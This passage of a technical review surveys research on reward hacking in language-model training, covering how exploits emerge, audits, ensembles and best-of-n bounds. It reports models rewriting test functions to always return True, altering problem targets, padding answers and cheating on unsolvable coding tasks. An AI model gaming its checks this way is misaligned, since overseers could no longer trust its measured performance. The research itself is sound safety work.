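*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict, before training, which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. The researchers measure how often the judge wrongly accepts each kind of bad answer and how often the starting policy writes it. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the starting policy, or about one in 9,200, belonged to any of 14 families of exploits. At that rate, a run with 4,096 responses per step would produce an exploit about every two steps, often enough to reinforce it if the judge accepted it. But 19 responses across 14 families are too few to show which exploits the policy produces most often, so even a sample this large gives only a rough forecast.

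Two policies can also exploit the same reward in different ways. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the policy could edit both the test file and the file that defined the problem. A 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned on examples before reinforcement learning, rewrote the verification function to always return "True". A 3-billion-parameter model without that fine-tuning changed the problem's target number to one it could reach. The models differed in both size and training, so the comparison can't show which mattered. A developer who tested only the smaller model and protected only the problem file would have left the test file open to the larger model's exploit.

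### Three effects of capability

A more capable policy can be more likely to produce an exploit at the start of training. For example, a policy must be able to write working code before it can usefully rewrite a test function. This doesn't apply to every exploit, since a weak policy is probably more likely than a strong one to return an empty answer.

A capable policy may also learn an exploit faster. Suppose an exploit starts with a probability of 1 in 100,000 and each training step adds a constant amount to its log-odds. After 100 steps, its probability is 0.15% if each step adds 0.05, 18% if each adds 0.10 and 97% if each adds 0.15. A threefold difference in learning speed can therefore separate a policy that almost never uses the exploit from one that almost always does. Policies could differ in learning speed because some generalise better between prompts. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026)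 reports that hacking rose with an exploit's universality, and that this effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model.

Better honest performance has the opposite effect, because GRPO gives an exploit a smaller advantage when most other responses in the group also earn the reward. The table assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a strong policy that writes an exploit ten times as often as a weak one.

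| Policy and problems | Honest success rate | Exploits per 100,000 responses | Advantage of each exploit | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak policy | 5% | 1 | 4.36 | 4.4 |
| Strong policy, ordinary problems | 90% | 10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| Strong policy, hard problems | 5% | 10 | 4.36 | 43.6 |

The strong policy's exploits are ten times as common as the weak policy's, but on ordinary problems they get less reinforcement in total. On hard problems they get ten times as much as the weak policy's. A learned reward model that scores the exploit above correct answers weakens the protection on ordinary problems, because the exploit then has a large advantage even in a group of correct answers.

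### Two early results

Gao and colleagues optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy reward model. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. The gold reward of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though the researchers had thought the larger policy might overoptimise sooner. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly identical. The researchers tested only two sizes and warn that the trend could break down with models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

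Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found a much stronger effect in simulations with hand-written rewards. They trained agents to control traffic, set Covid restrictions, give insulin and play the Atari game Riverraid, using nine proxy rewards that each differed from the true reward in a known way. Depending on the simulation, the largest agent had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned lower true reward. With four of those five, true reward fell suddenly once agents reached a certain size.

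In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged their cars into traffic, which slowed the other cars slightly. Large policies stopped their cars on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped cars stayed on the ramp.

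More capability sometimes raised the true reward. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger agents steered better, survived longer and collected more points.

The two studies need not conflict. The agents in the simulations learned from scratch, so a larger network could discover a strategy that a smaller one never found. Both language models had already learned from human demonstrations, and either could probably find an exploit such as writing longer answers. The larger language model was also only five times the size of the smaller. Gao and colleagues compared the two at equal KL divergence, which removes differences in how fast the policies moved, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents after training. Pan and colleagues also saw no fall in true reward with four of their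 nine proxies.

### Larger and reasoning-trained policies

In a more recent experiment on language models, larger policies did decline sooner, but only with one of two kinds of judge. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies to write stories. The reward came from a 4-billion-parameter language model that compared two stories. One version of this judge gave only its verdict, while a "thinking" version wrote out its reasoning first. The thinking judge was more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. The gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes.

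For each policy, the table shows how much higher the peak gold rating was under the verdict-only judge than under the thinking judge, in Elo points, the unit used to rate chess players. It also shows when the gold rating peaked under the thinking judge, in runs of about 460 steps.

| Policy parameters | Lead of the verdict-only judge | 95% interval | Peak under the thinking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
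| 0.6 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 | Near the end |
| 1.7 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 | Near the end |
| 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 | About step 320 |
| 8 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 | About step 130 |

The thinking judge did slightly better with the smallest policy, though the interval includes zero, and far worse with the largest. A developer who compared the judges on the 0.6-billion-parameter policy could easily have chosen the wrong one for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Even under the thinking judge, however, the largest policy reached the highest peak quality, though it also declined earlier.

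The evidence depends heavily on the gold judge, which is a verdict-only Qwen3 model. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different Qwen model to compare some of the best stories from 4-billion-parameter policies, stories from the verdict-only runs won just 42 of 80 comparisons. In one of those runs, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. The intervals also don't include variation between repeated training runs.

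If larger policies exploit a fixed judge sooner, the cause could be the judge's weakness or the gap in capability between policy and judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that, within one model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. Both explanations predict this, because weakening the judge also widens the gap.

#### Tests of finished models

Most evidence about the largest models comes from coding and tool-use tests that involve no training against a learned reward model. These tests show how readily the models exploit a flawed score when they have the opportunity. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason, on identical tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, gives exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The two models are closely related, so the difference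 probably comes from training rather than size. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from such comparisons, because models also differ in training, prompting and tasks.

Other tests found less exploitation by stronger models. *SpecBench* (2026) gave coding agents some tests they could see and held others back. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between their scores on the visible and hidden tests, but even the strongest did not eliminate it. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, while OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems, though there were only nine of these. The researchers note that the exploitation may simply have moved to harder tasks.

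Some evidence supports that explanation. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) gave twenty tasks to eight leading coding models and found that more of them tended to try cheating on tasks at the edge of their ability. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts at coding tasks that had no honest solution, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. A falling exploit rate on a fixed set of tasks may therefore mean only that the tasks have become easy for the model.

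### Reward models from the policy's own family

Developers often build the policy and the reward model from the same pretrained model or model family. The two may then share blind spots, which could make the reward model easier to exploit. A related reward model might instead assess the policy's responses better. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both possibilities with small models (1 to 2 billion parameters) from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families.

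A fair test needs reward models of equal accuracy. Trained on the same 20,000 comparisons, the Qwen reward model was 86.6% accurate on held-out pairs, compared with 79.7% for Llama and 78.6% for OLMo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained other Qwen reward models on only 3,000 comparisons, which lowered their average accuracy to 79.5%. The Qwen and Llama reward models used in reinforcement learning were both 79.8% accurate. The training responses came in equal shares from the three families, so no reward model was trained on more text from its own family than from another. The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama.

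The researchers borrow the economic term "rent" for proxy reward that the gold reward does not support. They measure exploitation with a capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain)

Both gains are in standard deviations. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the gold reward by 1.2, the index is 0.4, meaning that 40% of the proxy gain is not matched by a gain in gold reward. An index above 1 means that the gold reward has fallen.

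Qwen and Llama policies were each trained against both reward models for 600 steps, with three runs of each combination. The policies were then asked factual questions, as well as questions about nonexistent laws, novels and other things.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Invented details about nonexistent things | Gave no answer to factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% |
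| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% |

The average index was 0.54 when the policy and reward model shared a family and 0.52 when they didn't. The choice of policy mattered much more. Both Llama policies had higher indices. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the policies' weaker starting point, which they say left less real quality for training to gain. In this experiment, the less capable policies' proxy gains reflected less real improvement. The gold reward levelled off in these runs but barely fell, probably because of the KL penalty.

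The reward model largely determined what the policies learned to do. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details than to honest uncertainty, and policies trained against it nearly always invented details. Policies trained against the Llama reward model often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. The policy also affected which exploits mattered. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported reward when a Qwen policy trained against the Qwen reward model, and 8% when a Llama policy did. Best-of-n selection from the Qwen policy gained no unsupported reward through formatting, so this exploit emerged only in training.

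Reward models overrated their own family's responses by 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations. This bias was present before any optimisation and barely changed as best-of-n went up to 256 samples. Adding the same bonus to every response from one policy doesn't change which response best-of-n selects or the advantages used in RL, but it would skew the results if a developer used the reward model to compare responses from different families.

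Wang and colleagues compared capture indices at a KL divergence of 4 nats to test whether training let policies exploit related reward models more than unrelated ones. Under reinforcement learning, the index changed by 0.002 when the policy and reward model shared a family, with a 95% interval from −0.100 to 0.101. This shows no sign of extra exploitation, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate effect. The amount of reward model training data made a much clearer difference. With best-of-64, the average index fell from 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 comparisons to 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

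### Frequent audits during training

Wang and colleagues also tested whether occasional checks with the gold reward could limit exploitation. Most responses received the usual proxy reward. With probability p, training audited a response and gave it

gold reward − F · max(0, rent − τ)

F sets the size of the fine, and τ is the amount of rent that goes unpunished. The researchers chose τ so that 90% of the starting policy's responses fell below it. In the main comparison, they kept p times F equal to 1, so fines were heavier when audits were rarer. Every run used a Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. Two language models from an unrelated family judged how often the trained policy beat the starting policy.

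| Training | Responses audited | Fine F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare audits, heavy fines | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent audits, light fines | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

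Each tenfold increase in audit frequency raised the win rate by 3.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 6.5. Rare audits halved the capture index but hardly improved the win rate. The win rate is better evidence here because audits train the policy directly on the gold reward that the index uses.

Heavy fines probably worked badly because they made training noisy. The lowest advantage was −28.7 with 2% of responses audited, compared with −7.5 at 20%, so a few fined responses dominated the updates. The benefit of frequent audits might be smaller under GRPO, which would have kept every advantage above −2.65 with the eight responses per prompt used here.

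More frequent audits also give the policy more gold reward to learn from. With 5% of responses audited, audits without fines improved the win rate by 1.4 points and audits with fines improved it by 4.3, so the fines seem to account for most of the gain at that frequency. The paper doesn't report this comparison at 20%. Over a whole run, auditing 2% of responses takes about 6,100 gold judgements and auditing 20% takes about 61,000, which would be expensive if people had to make them.

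Targeted audits checked responses that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than a reward model from another family did. They gave the best win rate of any approach except auditing everything, but no more improvement per audit than random checks. The researchers had set the threshold to audit 5% of responses, but the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed, and the share audited rose to 8.2%. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which could mean the policy had learned to avoid audits but may also be due to chance.

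### Moving to the next policy

Developers often train a new model on outputs from an older one, which can pass on the older model's exploits. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews an experiment in which six models learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began to exploit the tests, and their true reward collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all. Testing the reward with only one of those four would have suggested that it was safe.

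A policy can also become more likely to exploit a reward before its behaviour changes much. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes direct probes that test what a policy has learned about its proxy reward and how to exploit it. Some checkpoints exploited the reward in under 5% of responses but scored high on these probes. Twenty steps later, their average exploit rate was 37%. Checkpoints that exploited the reward in 15 to 30% of responses but scored low on the probes averaged 25% after the same number of steps. A low exploit rate at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the policy's rate will still be low a few steps later.

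Results from a small policy can still help with a larger one. The forecasts by Deng and colleagues are an example, though they also needed samples from the larger model. Such samples can miss behaviour that training will make common, such as the images that only the reinforcement-trained generator produced. Testing a reward model for a new policy therefore requires a new training run with that policy.

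## What an audit of a reward model must state

Few developers have the compute to do a training run with every reward model they consider. Most choose one using tests that need less compute, such as accuracy on a benchmark or results under best-of-n, and then use it for reinforcement learning. This works only if a good result on the test predicts a good result under reinforcement learning.

### One benchmark, two optimisers

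*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well its benchmark predicts results under best-of-n and under PPO. The benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. On most prompts, a reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

For best-of-n, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. Across the reward models, the average test result of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the benchmark score. A developer who plans to use best-of-16 can therefore learn a lot about a reward model from its benchmark score alone.

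The benchmark was much less informative about PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model against 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on nine tasks. The starting policy averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version.

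Some reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to improve the policy at all. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu. Those two models share a pretrained model and a tokenizer, so they differ only in their later training. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts than PPO used. Lowering the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.0325 didn't close the gap for the mismatched reward models. The cause is uncertain, since Wang and colleagues found that a shared model family had no clear effect on exploitation once they had matched the reward models' accuracy and training responses. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model.

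The PPO results can't reveal overoptimisation, because they come from the best checkpoint of each reward model's runs. A reward model whose policy peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one whose policy reached the same peak and stayed there.

### Ensembles under best-of-n and PPO

An ensemble combines several reward models, in the hope that if one overrates a response, the others won't. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

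| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Exploit of one reward model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The mean favours the exploit, while the other two rules favour the honest answer.

With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, Coste and colleagues saw no overoptimisation under the two cautious rules. The mean led to overoptimisation when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation over 3,000 steps but didn't prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which made the final policy considerably worse.

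These cautious ensembles therefore prevent overoptimisation under best-of-12,500 and under PPO with a small penalty, but not under PPO without one. PPO may simply have optimised harder. Some PPO runs passed 150 nats of KL divergence, whereas best-of-12,500 corresponds to 8.4, although the two figures aren't directly comparable.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues also studied ensembles under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Neither kind eliminated reward hacking, because all the members shared some errors.

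#### Tests that change more than the optimiser

Papers that propose new reward models often report results under both best-of-n and PPO but change other things between the tests. *APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested best-of-n on two Qwen2.5 policies, and the gold score kept rising as n increased to 405. For PPO, it used a Llama policy and measured performance on nine benchmarks instead, where the average score rose from 55.7 to 58.6.

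Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, used small reward models for best-of-n and a larger one for PPO. PPO improved two policies by 12.2 and 6.6 points according to the printed averages, but the averages before and after training appear to cover different sets of tasks. Over the eight tasks in their table, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points. Two human experts preferred the first policy's answers after PPO to its answers before, by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. These studies offer some evidence that the new training methods help, but they can't show whether a reward model's result under best-of-n predicts its result under PPO.

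### A check that predicted the kind of failure

A test that takes little compute might predict more if it looked for the kinds of error that training exploits. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tried this on a task where they could compute the true reward exactly. A small program decides whether to allow or block a request, using ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. A language model explains the decision by naming the features responsible. Since the program has only 124,416 possible inputs, they can calculate which features matter in each case. The true reward combines precision (the share of named features that matter) with recall (the share of a minimal set of reasons that the explanation names).

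They then built faulty verifiers. One tests only sufficiency, which is whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. It gives the maximum score to an explanation that names eight features when only three matter, although that explanation's precision is 3/8 and its true reward is about 0.55.

Before training, the researchers ran each verifier on prepared explanations and recorded its selection error and the sign of its average scoring error. The selection error is how often the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. The sign shows whether the verifier scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy, whose true reward started at 0.731, for 150 steps against each verifier. Where the table gives two rewards, they come from two runs.

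| Verifier | Selection error | True reward after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | Improvement |
| Can't tell three related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 | Improvement |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 | Diluted signal |
| Sufficiency only | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Final decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | Almost no signal |

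The recall and sufficiency verifiers are optimistic, and training with either one led the policy to name too many features. The verifier that checked only the final decision soon gave every response full marks, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps. This verifier had the highest selection error but did less damage than the sufficiency verifier because training had almost stopped. The researchers therefore needed three things to predict the kind of failure: the selection error, its sign, and a short trial run to see how often all the scores in a group were equal.

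They also fitted a formula for the damage, which is the true reward lost compared with training on the exact reward:

damage ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with some signal. The coefficient β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. In the first sufficiency run, 82 of the 150 steps had a signal, so the formula gives 1.81 × 0.208 × 0.55, or about 0.21, compared with measured damage of 0.20. The match is only a rough check, because the researchers fitted the formula with selection errors from a separate set of explanations.

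The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the work with a second implementation. The sufficiency verifier reduced the true reward in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally. The fitted coefficients fell to 0.57 and 0.18. Differences in numerical precision and in the number of trainable weights did not explain the change.

Two further comparisons kept the verifier the same and changed either the optimiser or the starting policy. With random errors on 15% of features, the true reward ended at 0.678 when the optimiser clipped large gradients and at 0.083 when it didn't. With the sufficiency verifier and Phi-3.5-mini as the policy, the damage was 0.017 from a weak starting version and 0.087 from a version with more initial training. The verifier's errors indicated what would go wrong, but the severity also depended on the optimiser and the policy.

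The check also relied on knowing what to look for. The prepared explanations included padded ones, and the researchers had an exact reward for comparison. A developer with a reward model for open-ended writing has neither an exact reward nor a complete list of possible exploits.

### How specific a claim should be

The experiments so far give good reason to state the optimiser, the optimisation strength and the policy alongside any claim that a reward model is robust. Changing any one of these has turned a good result into a bad one, even though the reward function stayed the same.

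One objection is that the list has no natural end, since gradient clipping, prompt order and the random seed can also matter. A claim that holds only for the exact run that produced it doesn't help anyone plan a new one.

A claim can cover a range of settings if the developer tests that range. Testing five seeds and three learning rates supports a broader claim than a single run does. Any claim beyond the tested range is a prediction. A result at 300 training steps probably holds at 310, but the results of Malik and colleagues show that it is much riskier to assume a good result under best-of-16 will hold under PPO with a mismatched policy. An audit can include such predictions as long as it keeps them separate from the test results.

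#### Why an unconditional claim is out of reach

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. They prove that over all possible policies, including random mixtures of responses, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy.

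A proxy can fail this condition even if it ranks every response correctly. Suppose responses A, B and C have gold rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and proxy rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0.

| Policy | Expected gold reward | Expected proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A 45% of the time, C 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the gold reward. Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy's scores, which is correct, so it could never lower the gold reward in this way. The proxy is therefore unhackable over the policies that best-of-n can produce from a given starting policy, but hackable over all policies. A developer has to name the optimiser to specify which set of policies a claim about hackability covers.

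The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible change of policy, except in the special cases above. It doesn't imply that training will do harm. In this example, fully maximising the proxy leads to always writing A, which is the best policy.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a low enough average error on test data limits regret, the true reward lost relative to the best policy. It also proves that, for any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow a large regret. Similar problems remain when training penalises departures from a reference policy.

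A simple calculation shows why "low enough" is a strict requirement. If the average error on test responses is E, and every possible response has a probability of at least m in the test data, then the error on any one response is at most E/m. The response with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward at most 2E/m below that of the best response. With E = 0.001 and m = 0.01, that is 0.2. But a language model can write more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses, so some of them must have probabilities below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, which makes the bound too large to be useful.

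### One worst-case test

A developer might hope to replace all this detail with one very demanding test, because if an attacker with full access to the reward model can't find an exploit, ordinary training probably won't find one either.

Research on adversarial attacks against image classifiers offers a precedent. A claim of robustness in that field normally comes with a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows, what the attacker wants and which changes to the input are allowed. A typical limit is that no pixel may change by more than 8 of its 255 brightness levels. A classifier that withstands every such change may still fail when someone rotates the image, but the claim doesn't cover rotation. Worst-case claims about classifiers therefore also have a stated scope, but it is a set of inputs rather than a training procedure.

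For a reward model, the set of inputs could be all possible text. That is the right choice if strangers can submit text for scoring, but it is too strict for most other uses, because an ordinary policy would almost never write the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found. A test that every available reward model fails also doesn't help a developer choose between them.

An exploit proves that the reward model has a flaw, but a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. In *Reward Under Attack*, for example, the Qwen process reward model withstood a gradient search but then failed under ordinary GRPO.

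#### Can optimisers be put in order?

The worst-case approach would be more useful if optimisers could be ranked so that a reward model that withstood the strongest would also withstand all the others. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) rely on a similar idea in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They train a language model, the attacker, to find responses that a reward model overrates, and a classifier to recognise those responses from the reward model's internal activations. The attacker also learns to avoid detection. They then freeze the classifier and use it in ordinary PPO to reduce the reward of suspicious responses. They argue that a classifier trained against a deliberate attacker will withstand the milder pressure of ordinary training.

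The classifier greatly reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of sycophantic answers was 34.1% before training, 67.6% after ordinary PPO and 36.4% after PPO with the classifier. For programs that gamed their tests, the figures were 3.8%, 56.9% and 18.4%. So even with the classifier, the gaming rate rose almost fivefold under PPO, supposedly the milder optimiser. The classifier may also have missed some of the attacker's exploits, in which case it had not fully passed the harder test either.

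Even with best-of-n alone, a reward model can pass at the highest strength and fail at lower ones. Suppose a policy usually writes an ordinary answer with a gold reward of 1. Once in 100 responses it writes an exploit with a gold reward of −1, and once in 10,000 it writes an excellent answer with a gold reward of 2. The reward model scores the excellent answer highest, then the exploit, then the ordinary answer.

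| n | Exploit returned | Excellent answer returned | Expected gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.98 |
| 100 | 63% | 1% | −0.25 |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 2.00 |

A developer who tested the reward model only at n = 100,000 would approve it and could then deploy it at n = 100, where it does the most harm. An audit therefore needs to report results at several optimisation strengths, up to the maximum.

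A true ordering is possible when a proof covers a whole set of policies. If a developer could prove that the gold reward doesn't fall for any policy whose density ratios stay below 64, the proof would cover best-of-n for every n up to 64, as well as its softened versions. Running an optimiser gives weaker evidence because it tests only the few policies the optimiser produced.

### Are cheap tests good enough?

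The practical argument for low-compute tests is that the alternative is often no test. A developer with 100 candidate reward models can't run PPO on each. The correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 is high, and the check by Arunkumar and colleagues predicted the kind of failure without much training. Deng and colleagues used samples from the untrained policy to forecast when a known loophole would take over. Some errors may also matter less than expected, since Arunkumar and colleagues cite Plesner and colleagues (2026), who report that training tolerates random verifier errors of up to 15%.

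Benchmark accuracy is useful for choosing a shortlist of reward models. Malik and colleagues describe it as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results, so a developer can safely discard the models at the bottom of the ranking. A developer may need only a benchmark before using best-of-16 on familiar prompts.

A reward model's place on the shortlist does not show that it will be robust under training. Fang and colleagues found reward models that performed alike under best-of-n but differently under PPO. The reported tolerance for random errors does not extend to systematic ones. Arunkumar and colleagues cite Egashira and colleagues (2026), who introduced systematic errors into an arithmetic verifier and found that the overall error rate did not predict whether training slowed or collapsed.

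Best-of-n tests can take a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues' test at n = 12,500 took about 700 hours on A100 graphics processors for 1,000 prompts and a small policy. With a larger policy, a short reinforcement learning run might take less compute than a best-of-n test and provide more relevant evidence.

### Checking for exploits during training

Another way to avoid relying on an advance test is to watch for exploits during training and correct them as they appear. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how to do this when a reliable check is too resource-intensive to run on every response. In their main experiment, they used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy on LeetCode problems, with 16 responses per prompt. The policy could pass a weak check and earn the reward by writing its own test function. The researchers ran the problem's real test suite,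 which was the reliable check, on about a third of the responses that had passed the weak one. About a quarter of all responses were already exploits when the experiment began.

The reward given to a caught exploit mattered. A response that passes earns 3.5 points and an ordinary failure earns 0.5. In a group of four exploits and twelve failures, the exploits pass if there are no checks, and each has an advantage of about +1.7. If a check catches every exploit and gives it 0.5, all 16 responses score the same, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. The researchers instead gave caught exploits −2.5, which is as far below 0.5 as 3.5 is above it. This reverses every advantage in the group, so the update makes the exploits less likely.

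The choice of responses to check mattered just as much. An exploit has the largest advantage when few other responses in its group pass, so the researchers checked the groups with the fewest passes first. The table shows the share of exploits in the last 10 of 40 steps, over three runs of each method that used checks.

| Responses checked | Exploits at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Random single responses | 46–56% |
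| Random groups | 36–52% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | Near 0% |

The successful method also needed about half as many checks as either random method, because the number of passing responses fell as exploits disappeared. A budget of 20% of passing responses was enough to suppress the exploits, but with a budget of 10%, two runs ended with exploits making up 40% and 45% of responses.

The researchers could often predict these results by calculating the average advantage that the starting policy's exploits would receive under the planned checks. They predicted that exploitation would die out if this average was negative. They were right in 33 of 39 runs across two tasks, including 13 of the 16 runs for which they had committed to the prediction in advance.

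Checks of this kind can reduce the need to establish in advance that a reward is safe, but they make the result depend also on the budget, the penalty and the rule for choosing responses, so claims of robustness become no simpler. The prediction used the reward, the training algorithm and samples from the policy. Targeting the checks doesn't always help. In the audits of Wang and colleagues, which targeted disagreement between two reward models, each targeted check was no more effective than a random one.

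Li and colleagues ran their experiments for only 40 steps and assumed that the reliable check was correct. They acknowledge that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots. For open-ended writing, the reliable check might be a person, who can't read thousands of responses per run and may also have blind spots.

### A guarantee for best-of-64

For best-of-n, a developer can sometimes replace prediction with a bound. Suppose the developer draws 300,000 prompts at random from those that users send, samples one response to each from the policy, and finds no exploit. If the exploit rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives

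p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300,000) ≈ 0.00000999

With 95% confidence, the policy writes an exploit in fewer than 1 in 100,000 responses. Best-of-64 sampling can make an exploit at most 64 times as likely, so the exploit rate under best-of-64 is below 64 in 100,000.

This bound holds even if the exploits are concentrated on a few prompts. On a prompt where the policy writes an exploit with probability q, best-of-64 returns one with probability at most 64q, and the average of 64q over all prompts is 64p. But the prompts have to be independent. Sampling 100 responses to each of 3,000 prompts also gives 300,000 responses but supports a much weaker claim. If one prompt in 2,000 always triggered an exploit, the true rate would be 50 times the bound, and a sample of 3,000 prompts would contain no such prompt 22% of the time.

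The bound grows in proportion to n. With the same 300,000 responses, the bound is 0.5% for best-of-512 and 8.2% for best-of-8,192. Keeping it below 0.064% at n = 8,192 would take more than 38 million responses.

The developer could instead run best-of-64 on 4,688 prompts, which also takes about 300,000 responses. Only the 4,688 selected responses would need judging, and finding no exploit among them would give almost exactly the same bound at n = 64. But unlike the test on unselected responses, which covers every n, this test gives no bound for n = 16, where an exploit might be selected more often because there are fewer excellent answers to outscore it.

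#### Why it doesn't extend to reinforcement learning

The bound depends on a limit to how much the optimiser can multiply any output's probability (the density ratio), and reinforcement learning has no such limit. If training multiplies an exploit's probability by 100,000, an exploit that initially appeared in 1 of every 100,000 outputs can appear in every output.

Limiting the KL divergence gives little protection, because a rare exploit can become common without raising the divergence much. At 3.17 nats, the usual figure for best-of-64, an exploit with a base probability of 1 in 100,000 could make up 33% of a trained policy's responses, whereas best-of-64 would return it for at most 0.064% of prompts.

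The developer can repeat the test on 300,000 responses from the trained policy. This bounds that policy's exploit rate, but the bound doesn't extend to later checkpoints because further training can change the rate again.

#### What the bound assumes about detection

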